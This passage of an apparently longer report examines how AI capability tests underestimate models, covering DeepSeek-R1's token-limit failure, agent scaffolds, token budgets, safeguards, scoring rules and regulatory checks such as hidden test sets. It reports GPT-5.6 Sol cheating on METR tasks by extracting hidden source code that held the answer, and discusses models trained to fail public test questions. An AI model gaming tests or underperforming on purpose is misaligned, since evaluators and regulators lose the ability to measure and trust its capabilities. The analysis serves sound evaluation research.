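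With the better scores (84.0% on MMLU-Pro and Epoch AI's two figures), the formula gives R1 an S of 1.33 even if its HumanEval score is zero, which is already above the GPT-4o line. If R1 solved 90% of HumanEval's programming problems, about as many as GPT-4o, S would be 3.11, level with the best model in the table. The accidental gap would then be 5.8 units on a scale where the best and worst models are 7.1 apart. This reconstruction is rough because it combines scores from different procedures and because the researchers fitted the weights to a table that included the faulty row.

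R1's 7.1% on GPQA-diamond is also well below what guessing would give, probably because missing answers count as wrong. If R1 was right about as often as usual on the questions it finished, it finished only about one in ten. The low score is not evidence that R1 failed deliberately.

The failure also reversed the ranking of two related models. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base as its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and in the company's tests R1 does better than V3 on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and mathematics. In the European table, V3 scores 1.83 and R1 scores −2.66. V3 could evidently answer within the limit, so the training that improved R1 also lowered its score in this table.

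A token limit that is high enough for today's models soon becomes too low. Guo and colleagues allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens per answer. According to DeepSeek, the original model used an average of 12,000 tokens per mathematics competition problem, while the version released four months later used 23,000. The company set the maximum for its tests at 64,000. Epoch AI found that one of OpenAI's open models needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-diamond. If a regulator had fixed the limit to suit the first R1, the limit would have cut off its successors' answers, and every provider that followed the official procedure would have underelicited its model.

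In this case the outside tester got the low score and the developer got the high one. The researchers had nothing to gain from the low score and reported the failure themselves. But if a regulator had relied on their result, it would have exempted a model from the extra duties when that model belonged above the threshold.

Outside testers often reach an open model through a commercial host, whose faults can lower the model's scores, a problem developers can avoid. The label in the table shows that the researchers ran R1 through a host called Together. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, also used a third-party host for the tests in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or truncated answers and some had lower token limits than advertised. According to the news site The Decoder, Epoch AI's chart shows one model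 scoring about 80% on GPQA-diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. In that experiment, Epoch AI counted persistent technical errors as wrong answers, which it doesn't do in its regular tests, so a careful tester would see smaller differences. There is no evidence that the host caused R1's problem.

Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that their table may contain other unidentified special cases. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scores 1.5% on GPQA-diamond but 80.5% on HumanEval, an odd combination that they do not discuss. R1's failure was easy to recognise because the model was famous and its developer had published high scores. Evaluators would not have those clues for a new model from a little-known company.

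### New benchmarks, same calculation

The models and benchmarks in the example are now out of date. The data are from February 2025, and by July the researchers thought that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. Their six-monthly updates would replace benchmarks and test procedures as well as thresholds. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, and Epoch AI lists a best score of 98% on the hardest level of MATH.

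Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Under the European proposal, a benchmark counts as saturated when the three best models are within one point of its ceiling. GPQA-diamond would narrowly fail to meet that definition if the ceiling were 100%, but the proposal lets the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for faulty questions.

A regulator that used the method today would need new benchmarks, a new reference model and new weights. It could still divide a model's margin by the weights to see how much underelicitation the result can withstand. Saturation reduces that tolerance because the spread of scores shrinks near the ceiling, so each point counts for more. If the spread on GPQA-diamond fell from 15 points to 5 and nothing else changed, a loss of 8 points on that benchmark, rather than 24, would erase a margin like Claude's.

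Adding benchmarks reduces the effect of a single weak test. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 for its own capability index. But a provider that tests slightly weakly on every benchmark lowers the average as much with 59 benchmarks as with four.

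## Why agent evaluations are especially open to underelicitation

The worked example used four question-and-answer benchmarks and left out the two agent tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose. One of these uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of what is wrong, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. It reads files, runs commands, edits the code, checks the result and tries again. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues observe in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) that the score combines skill at writing the repair with skill at searching the code, using tools and following a particular workflow and output format. A model that could write the repair may still fail because it lacks one of the other skills.

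A few settings can fully specify a question-and-answer test. Hobbhahn and colleagues ask for step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples, a fixed amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and one or three runs through the questions. Their list omits the token limit, the setting that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's score, but adding it would take only one more number.

An agent evaluation needs a program around the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides this program into three procedures, C, U and T. At each step, C builds the text that the model sees from the state of the run, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. U carries out the action that the model replies with, collects the result and updates the state. T checks whether the run should stop. After the run, a scoring rule R converts its record into a score between 0 and 1. In the notation for elicited performance,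 P(m, e), the procedure e now contains C, U, T and R, and whoever runs the test has to write or choose all four.

The tester of an agent has to choose at least nine things: scaffold, tools, context management, reasoning effort, step and token limits, number of attempts, computing environment, safeguards and scoring rule. If each had only three defensible options, there would be 3^9 = 19,683 possible test procedures, and a regulator usually sees the score from just one.

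### Why small losses matter on a long task

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before. It then completes the task with probability p^n. Over 50 steps, 98% reliability per step gives a 36% success rate, and 95% gives 8%. On a single question, the same drop in reliability would lower the success rate by three percentage points. Even a drop from 98% to 97% per step lowers the success rate over 50 steps from 36% to 22%.

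Fifty steps is a realistic length. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen models in a scaffold called OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, a similar collection of coding problems. The models made between 40 and 72 tool calls, and the stronger model made more.

The formula is only approximate, because steps are not fully independent and one failure does not always ruin the task. An agent can recover from a failed step by running its code, seeing an error message and fixing the mistake. If it repairs half its mistakes, 95% reliability per step effectively becomes 97.5%, and success over 50 steps rises from 8% to 28%.

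Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half the tasks and is 90% reliable per step on the other half. Its average reliability is still 95%, but it completes about 50% of the tasks, because it finishes all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. For a given average reliability p, p^n underestimates the completion rate when reliability varies between tasks.

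So the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. But a harness that makes each step slightly less reliable, or makes mistakes harder to notice, will usually reduce a model's performance far more on a long task than on a single question.

### The scaffold

The scaffold sets how the model alternates between planning, acting and checking. The simplest common design, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

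*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds. In one, the model acts as a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts with tools, and a rater that reviews progress. In the other, the model writes a full plan and then follows it. Starace ran five models in each scaffold on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model had three attempts at each question.

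The largest difference was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two levels, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. Those figures leave out attempts that failed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the client software could not read. This fault mostly hit the two structured scaffolds. If the errors count as wrong answers, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffold halves. The gaps on the harder level, in percentage points, were:

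| Model | Errors counted as wrong | Faulty attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Neither column gives a fully fair comparison. Counting the errors penalises the structured scaffolds for server faults, while excluding them means the scaffolds are no longer tested on quite the same questions. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it lacked a text editor, so its gaps reflect differences in tools as well as scaffold. Even so, a 14-point gap for a leading model is substantial, and the true gap could be larger.

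A tester could easily defend choosing ReAct, because it is the default in the widely used software package Starace took it from. It was also Opus's best scaffold on the easier questions, at 83% with errors counted as wrong. A tester who chose ReAct after trying all three scaffolds on those questions would then have lost 14 points on the harder ones.

The same model can also solve different problems with different scaffolds. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 coding problems, all running GPT-4o. The model solved 147 problems with the best scaffold and between 102 and 119 with each of the others. It solved 52 problems with all five scaffolds and 184 with at least one, so a test using only the best scaffold would have missed 37 problems that the model could solve.

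Luck may account for some of those 37, because Hao and colleagues report no repeated runs that would separate luck from the effect of the scaffold. A single scaffold that always solved 102 problems and had a 50% chance of solving each of 90 others would average 147 per run, but over five runs it would solve about 189 at least once. The totals are firmer evidence of the scaffold's effect, because the best scaffold solved at least 28 more problems than any other, and luck of this kind would typically change a total by about five.

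### Tools

Tools determine which actions the model can take, such as running commands, searching the web or changing part of a file. Without a tool for small edits, a model may have to rewrite a whole file to change one line, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues include an editing tool in their minimum scaffold for this reason. A tester may have good reasons to withhold other tools, such as internet access, which a model might use to find the answers to a public benchmark or do damage outside the test.

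A model also has to express its actions in a form the scaffold can read. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested several open coding models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. One model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, had a reported score of 52.6% in OpenHands, the scaffold its developers had trained it in. It scored 44.2% in Claude Code, 37.6% in a minimal scaffold and only 8.4% in OpenCode. Most of the OpenCode runs contained no action the scaffold could read, because the model wrote its tool calls in a different format.

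The untrained version of the same model scored 18.4% in OpenCode. On that scaffold alone, the training seems to have made the model worse, but in OpenHands it raised the score by more than 23 points. OpenCode is widely used and supports models from many companies, so a tester who chose it would not look careless. The format problem is easy to see in the record of a run but not in the score.

Even well-maintained software can have such gaps. Starace had to patch the testing framework before Gemini could use its built-in search together with the other tools.

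### Context management and reasoning effort

A long run soon produces more text than a model can take in at once, or more than a tester wants to pay for. Context management determines what the model sees at each step: the full history, the most recent part, a summary, or notes it has written for itself.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in the one that kept its reasoning, which is the clearest example of how much keeping the reasoning can matter. A model that has lost the reasoning behind a rule of the game may later act on a wrong rule, so each step becomes less reliable.

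According to ARC Prize, the run with the standard harness cost about $26,000 and the run with the other harness about $19,000. The Next Web reports that, on games both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, the other harness used 49% fewer tokens and was more than three times as fast. A tester could therefore justify the standard harness because it keeps results comparable, but not because it saves money.

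Reasoning effort is the amount of thinking a model does before each action. More thinking usually helps up to a point, and the gains typically level off on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard one. Setting reasoning effort to maximum therefore doesn't show that a tester tried hard if the harness discards the reasoning.

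Testers have an honest reason to keep reasoning effort low, because reasoning can be expensive. Starace had planned to run every model with reasoning switched on, but the cost rose unpredictably in pilot runs, so he switched it off for all five. This kept the comparison between scaffolds fair and affordable, but Opus scored its 84% without reasoning, one of its main aids.

### Limits on steps, tokens and time

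Every agent evaluation needs a stopping point, because a stuck model would otherwise run forever. If a model needs 120 steps to complete a task and the limit is 100, its measured success rate is zero, no matter how reliable each step is. A limit can therefore hide an ability completely, while a poor scaffold may only make the model succeed less often.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' success rate on its cybersecurity tasks rose steadily as the token limit increased. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with a limit of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand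 what recent models can do.

The Decoder also reports that in AISI's tests on seven benchmarks, models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, and newer models gained disproportionately from larger token budgets. A token limit carried over from older models will therefore tend to hide the most capability in the newest models and on the longest tasks, which regulators are likely to care about most.

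A low token limit can still be sensible. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks the length of the cyber tasks that successive models can complete. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, this keeps results comparable, and without the limit the latest models succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate a length. The limit works for tracking a trend, but it lowers the scores. For its simulated attacks on whole computer networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still rising when it reached the limit.

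The effect of a token limit also depends heavily on which tokens count towards it. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the model rereads the whole history at every step. After 50 steps, the run contains 100,000 tokens of new material, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would stop this run just before the end if all processed tokens counted, whereas the run would use only 4% of the limit if only new material counted.

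Scaffolds also use tokens at very different rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) summarises their results as small differences in success and up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task. A token limit that is generous in one scaffold could therefore stop most runs in another. Vats and Golev also found that each scaffold tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenHands runs typically failed by reaching the maximum number of turns, and OpenCode runs by idling until time ran out.

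More tokens don't always help. In February, METR (2026) raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 on its software tasks from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding, because METR started from a limit that was already high and the two organisations used different tasks and models. For any given model, scaffold and set of tasks, extra tokens probably add little beyond some point, which testers can only find by trying limits above it.

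### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 5%, that chance is 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50, but a tester who allows one attempt will report about 5%.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 tasks on any given attempt, a tester who gives it one attempt per task has a 36% chance of seeing it fail them all. The tester could then truthfully report that the model solved none of the tasks, although it would probably solve most of them with 50 attempts at each.

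Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for the model and it has a 10% chance on each attempt at the others. Its average success rate is 5%, but its chance of solving a task at least once in 10 attempts is only 33%, and no number of attempts can raise that above 50%. If the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, further attempts add nothing. Variation between tasks therefore makes the formula for repeated attempts too optimistic and p^n too pessimistic.

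Whether the regulator should count repeated attempts depends on the harm. Someone trying to break into a computer system can see whether an attack worked and try again, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success. A single attempt is more realistic for a task where failure has serious consequences, or where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Cost is the usual reason for allowing few attempts, and it also limits the number of tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A score of about 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of 7 points, so a model could score 10 points too low by chance. A regulator would have trouble telling this from weak testing.

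### The computing environment

Agents need a machine to work on, and its faults can look like the model's failures. A program may run out of memory, a request may time out, or an account may run out of credit. Memory failures and timeouts can happen repeatedly in a long run, and a single fault may end it.

Starace's experiment had several such problems. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty were incomplete. Besides the unreadable error code, some runs produced more text than the model could accept, and others hit a limit on PDF length. Thangarajah and colleagues found that two of their models failed completely in Claude Code at first, because their context length conflicted with a limit built into the scaffold. The models worked once the researchers adjusted the setting.

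These researchers looked for the faults and reported them. A tester in a hurry might instead count the failed runs as failures of the model. When the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability, such strict scoring is the wrong kind of caution, because it can make the model look less capable than it is.

An artificial environment can also make a test too easy. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack some of the security features of real ones, so success there does not prove that the model could attack a well-defended company.

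### Safeguards

Commercial models often refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters may block their answers. Most tests score a refusal as zero. A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get from the product, which may well be the right thing to measure for some purposes. But it provides little evidence of what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

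One refusal can also end a long task of mostly harmless steps. Content filters stopped 28 attempts in Starace's experiment, although GAIA consists of ordinary assistant tasks. He could not tell what had triggered the filters because the software had not saved the model's unfinished reasoning. Blocks are presumably much more common in tests of hacking or biology.

An outside tester usually needs the provider's help to remove safeguards. For its tests in June, METR (2026) received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual restrictions. A provider that gives outsiders only the public product can limit what they find without changing any other setting.

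### The scoring rule

The same runs can produce very different results under different scoring rules. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

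METR's standard rule counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It thought the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

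Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since copying the answer doesn't show that a model can do the work. But it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success can overstate that ability. Leaving the runs out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which provide most of the information about a strong model.

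METR thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a vaguely worded task could lead to more cheating and, under the standard scoring rule, a lower score, even though the model's abilities are the same.

Smaller scoring faults can also matter. In its February tests, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Hao and colleagues describe agents that repaired the code they were working on but saved the change in a way that left their submission empty. A check before submission could raise an agent's success rate by more than 2%.

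### When a different harness makes little difference

Some careful comparisons have found much smaller effects. In February, METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of samples, which is effectively a tie. Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

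METR suggests that the products suit people who check on the agent's work, whereas METR's tasks run with no one watching. For example, GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also acknowledges that it adapted the two products only roughly and that better prompts might have improved their results moderately.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 AI research and development tasks. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its own company's harness and in OpenCode, with the same resource limits. No model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The average of the three runs varied slightly more, by up to 0.055 for one model.

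A more elaborate scaffold can even lower the score. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a minimal harness did better than Claude Code and another feature-rich harness when all three used the same leading model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, likewise finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. Published scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another, but extra features did not distinguish the better scaffolds.

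A regulator therefore can't treat a simple scaffold as a sign of weak testing, or the use of a provider's own product as proof of good testing. METR found little difference between simple scaffolds and providers' products after it inspected the runs in which the products did unusually badly and corrected the scoring faults. Without that work, the products would have looked worse than they were.

### Which settings matter most

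The largest losses occurred when something prevented the model from acting or from using its earlier work. The mismatch in tool format lowered SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B's score by 44 points, and the standard harness lowered Astra's by 37. For long tasks, limits on tokens and steps matter next most, because a limit that is too low prevents the model from completing the hardest tasks it could otherwise solve. The number of attempts can matter as much when a user can recognise a successful one. The choice between competent scaffolds often makes little difference once the tools work, the model keeps its context and the budget is ample, but Opus's result on GAIA shows that there are exceptions.

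It remains unclear whether the problem will shrink as models improve. In *Beyond the Model*, advanced harnesses mostly helped weaker models more, although the pattern was uneven for one model family. Starace predicted the same but found the opposite for Anthropic's models on harder questions. *Act As a Real Researcher* also found larger differences between harnesses with a leading model than with a weaker one. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) treats the effect of the harness as established but its dependence on model size as contested.

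Researchers have measured much less about how the settings combine, because most of these experiments change one or two and hold the others fixed. They can't show what happens when several settings are slightly weak at once. Suppose a model completes each step of a 50-step task with 98% reliability, so it finishes the whole task in 36% of attempts. A good test that allows three independent attempts per task would give 74% success. If a slightly worse scaffold lowers reliability per step to 97%, a token limit stops a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, and the tester allows only one attempt, the score falls to 16%. Each of these choices would be easy to defend, but nobody knows how often real tests combine them in this way.

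The evidence also comes mostly from coding, puzzles and general assistance, with AISI's work on cybersecurity as the main exception. None of these comparisons measures how much the harness affects scores in tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or how much safeguards lower an agent's score.

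## Declared test procedures and checks on low scores

A regulator can fix some of a test's settings in advance or require the provider to declare and defend its choices. If a model then scores low, the regulator can check the score against other evidence about the model.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

If providers run the tests themselves, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact instructions to prevent scores that are too high or too low. The four question-and-answer tests use step-by-step reasoning without worked examples, at temperature 1, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. The provider runs MMLU-Pro once and reports the average of three runs on GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval.

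Averaging several runs reduces the effect of randomness on the score. On the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond, the standard deviation due to chance is up to 3.6 points for a single run and up to 2.1 points for the average of three. Averaging works only if the provider reports the first three runs, so the regulator should ask for a log of every run.

The regulator could also supply the software. Inspect, an open-source framework for such tests, already contains the four benchmarks. Shared code specifies details that written instructions tend to miss, such as how to find the final answer in a long reply.

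The requirements for agent tests are much looser. Hobbhahn and colleagues looked for a minimum that every developer could reasonably meet, that wasn't tailored to one benchmark, and that left models "not terribly underelicited". They settled on three tools: bash for running commands, Python for running programs, and an editor that can change part of a file. Even this short list rules out some ordinary software, such as Inspect's basic agent, which has no robust editing tool.

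The list fixes the tools, and each benchmark has its own scoring rule, so seven of an agent evaluation's nine settings remain open. With three defensible options for each, 3^7 = 2,187 procedures would comply, compared with 19,683 if all nine were open. Also fixing the token limit and the number of attempts would reduce the total to 243. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that the regulator could supply the whole agent, which would leave almost no settings to choose.

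But a fixed procedure can also underelicit a model. A rule that required DeepSeek-R1's token limit or ARC Prize's standard harness would have done so. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updates every six months, which would limit this problem. They accept that the agent requirements may be conservative, as long as they don't fall too far behind the best current practice.

A regulator that wants both comparability and a good estimate of capability could ask for two scores, one from the official procedure and one from the best procedure the provider has tried. ARC Prize publishes such a pair. If the difference between the two scores grew, the regulator would have a warning that the official procedure was out of date. But a provider that could be harmed by a high second score has little reason to look for one.

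### Declaring and justifying the elicitation

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers that rely on test results to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model, they list three main assumptions: the testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one, and the elicitation was adequate.

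They think that if the developer can't justify these assumptions, nobody should use a low score to infer anything beyond the model's performance on those tests. Regulation could then forbid further development and some kinds of release. A weak test would help the developer only if it came with a convincing argument that a stronger test would have found little more.

The evidence needed to show that elicitation was adequate depends on the danger. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to show that its testers were better equipped than any likely misuser. For example, the testers might have a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. For a system that might cause harm on its own, Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify claiming that elicitation was adequate.

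Read strictly, the proposal would therefore stop work on any model that is safe only because it can't act on its own. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence. A regulator that doesn't could still apply the rule only to misuse, where developers have some chance of meeting it.

The outside experts would mostly see what the developer chose to write down. A written declaration is still useful because it commits the developer to factual claims. Choosing a poor scaffold is a matter of judgement and hard to punish, but a statement that a team spent four weeks trying three scaffolds is either true or false. Motivated neglect also becomes more awkward when someone has to sign a statement that the search was adequate.

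Riegler and colleagues ask only that providers publish capability as a lower bound, together with the elicitation conditions. For example, a provider would report that its model scored at least 40% with a given scaffold, token limit and number of attempts, rather than just that it scored 40%. Readers would then know which procedures nobody had tried.

Riegler and colleagues would have a company that serves a model from its own computers keep monitoring after release, because it can watch how users elicit the model's abilities. A company that lets anyone download the model loses that oversight, so they would have it do its elicitation testing before release. They also want independent testers to have the resources for work the provider cannot do.

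Reporting a score as a minimum corrects the common mistake of treating it as the model's upper limit. But if a model scores "at least 40%" and the threshold is 50%, the regulator still has to judge whether the test conditions were strong enough to show what the model can do.

### Scores with and without safeguards

Safeguards need separate treatment because they can greatly lower a model's score on dangerous questions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test two versions of each model. One is a "helpful-only" version that refuses nothing, which a company may have to train specially. The other is the version the public uses. The first test estimates what someone could do with a stolen model or after defeating its safeguards, and the second measures how well the safeguards work.

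An experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows how far a model's accuracy on test questions can diverge from its compliance with open requests. They had no access to unrestricted models, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, worded mildly enough that the public models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models with 10–15%.

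If a refusal counts as zero, o1 could have scored at most 15% on the open requests, but it answered more than 70% of the mild questions correctly. A regulator that saw only the lower figure might conclude that o1 knew little chemistry. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ in size and form.

Some people object that a company needs only one sound argument for safety, either that the unrestricted model lacks the ability or that the safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues reply that governments also need to plan for the worst case and to know whether today's safeguards will cope with stronger models. Even if one argument is enough, a company that claims its model lacks an ability still needs to test it without safeguards, because only that test supports the claim.

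A more practical worry is that the helpful-only version would be dangerous if it leaked. Bowen and colleagues propose limiting access to it and letting companies share detailed results confidentially with a government institute, which would publish a summary.

A review of company reports in early 2025 found that only OpenAI's report on o1 compared versions with and without safeguards in detail. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused, and some models that Meta described as "without guardrails" still refused requests. A regulator should therefore ask for the refusal rate along with the score.

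Outside evaluators at that time mostly tested the public versions, though METR more recently tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the safeguards corrects only one test setting, and an unrestricted model will still score low in a poor scaffold.

### What developers disclose

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation in their tests of dangerous capabilities. For five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) the entry reads "Not Mentioned".

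The other three gave different kinds of detail. Anthropic reported using flexible token limits, summaries of older material in one cybersecurity test, prompts revised after studying the model's failures, and helpful-only versions of its models for tests on weapons. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts on some cybersecurity tasks and listed special training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but didn't specify in its GPT-5 report which test used which technique. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity. In its tests of machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours of work either way.

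A regulator can use Google DeepMind's figures because another tester could reproduce them. OpenAI's list shows that its staff knew the techniques, but an outsider couldn't reconstruct any of the tests from it. All eight models are from 2025, so the comparison may not describe current reports.

Companies also make promises about elicitation in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 of these documents on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. One criterion was how well a company justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match real attackers. OpenAI scored 90% on it, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% each, and five companies 0%. Most companies scored 10% or less on accounting for improvements made after the test, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, that could raise a model's capability.

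The ratings cover what companies committed to do, and their practice can be better or worse. OpenAI's commitment on elicitation was rated highest, but its report on GPT-5 left out which techniques it had used where. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its rated framework, so its scores describe the old version.

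### Repeating the declared procedure

The most direct check on a score is to run the declared test again on the same model. Two honest testers will get slightly different results even with identical settings. On GPQA-diamond, with three runs each, chance alone can make the difference between their scores vary with a standard deviation of up to 2.9 points, so a gap of more than about 6 points probably has another cause. On the 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, with one run each, the standard deviation can reach 10 points, so only a gap of about 20 points would stand out as much. Replication is therefore least sensitive on agent tests, where providers have the most freedom.

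If the two scores agree, the provider probably described its test accurately, but the test may still have been poor. For example, repeating the test of DeepSeek-R1 with the same token limit would have produced the same low score.

If a replication produces a different score, the cause may be an innocent difference in settings, as Epoch AI thought it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more complete declaration makes replication more useful because it leaves fewer innocent explanations for a mismatch.

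Few companies have promised to let outsiders repeat their tests. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% and OpenAI 25% for third-party replication, the two highest scores, and noted that both companies reserved the right to decide whether to allow it. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

### Hidden questions

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks to be public so that providers can test their own models. They add that the authority may keep hidden test sets or run hidden benchmarks through an online interface, which prevents providers from training models on the questions.

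Suppose the regulator has two equally difficult sets of questions, one public and one hidden. A model that memorised the public answers will do better on the public set, and a model trained to fail the public questions will do better on the hidden set. With 200 questions in each set, the gap between the two scores can have a standard deviation of 5 points from chance alone, so the regulator should look for a difference of 10 points or more. It should also try both sets on several other models first, because if the hidden questions happen to be easier, every provider will appear to have trained its model to fail the public ones.

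Hidden questions work well for exposing changes aimed at particular questions. They won't expose a developer that made its model worse at a whole subject, since its scores on the hidden and known questions would fall together. They also won't expose plain underelicitation, since a model run in the same weak harness on both sets will do badly on both. The questions also lose their value with use, because a regulator that sends them to a model on the provider's computers reveals them to the provider.

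### Comparing a score with other scores

A regulator can also ask whether a score fits what is already known about the model. Models trained with more computation tend to score higher. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on earlier research in which a combined measure of capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the training computation F:

S ≈ α + β log₁₀ F

Here β is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in computation. If models trained with 10^24 operations typically scored 0 and those trained with 10^25 scored 1, one trained with 3 × 10^25 should score about 1.5, so a score of 0.2 would need an explanation.

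There may well be a good explanation for a score below the trend. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that predicting a model's abilities from such trends remains difficult, and the quality of the training data matters a great deal. A provider that contests the EU's presumption based on training compute is in effect claiming that its model falls below the trend. The regulator can't use the trend to refute that claim, but can use it as a reason to ask for an explanation.

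The score of a closely related model is often a better guide. DeepSeek-R1 scored far below DeepSeek-V3, which should have prompted a second look even if DeepSeek had published nothing.

Another way to predict a model's score on a benchmark is from its scores on other benchmarks. In the study's table, for example, Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, scored 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Yet it scored 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview.

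To see how unusual this is, take the 27 models that rank above Llama-2-7B and fit a straight line to their scores on the two tests. In percentage points, the result is

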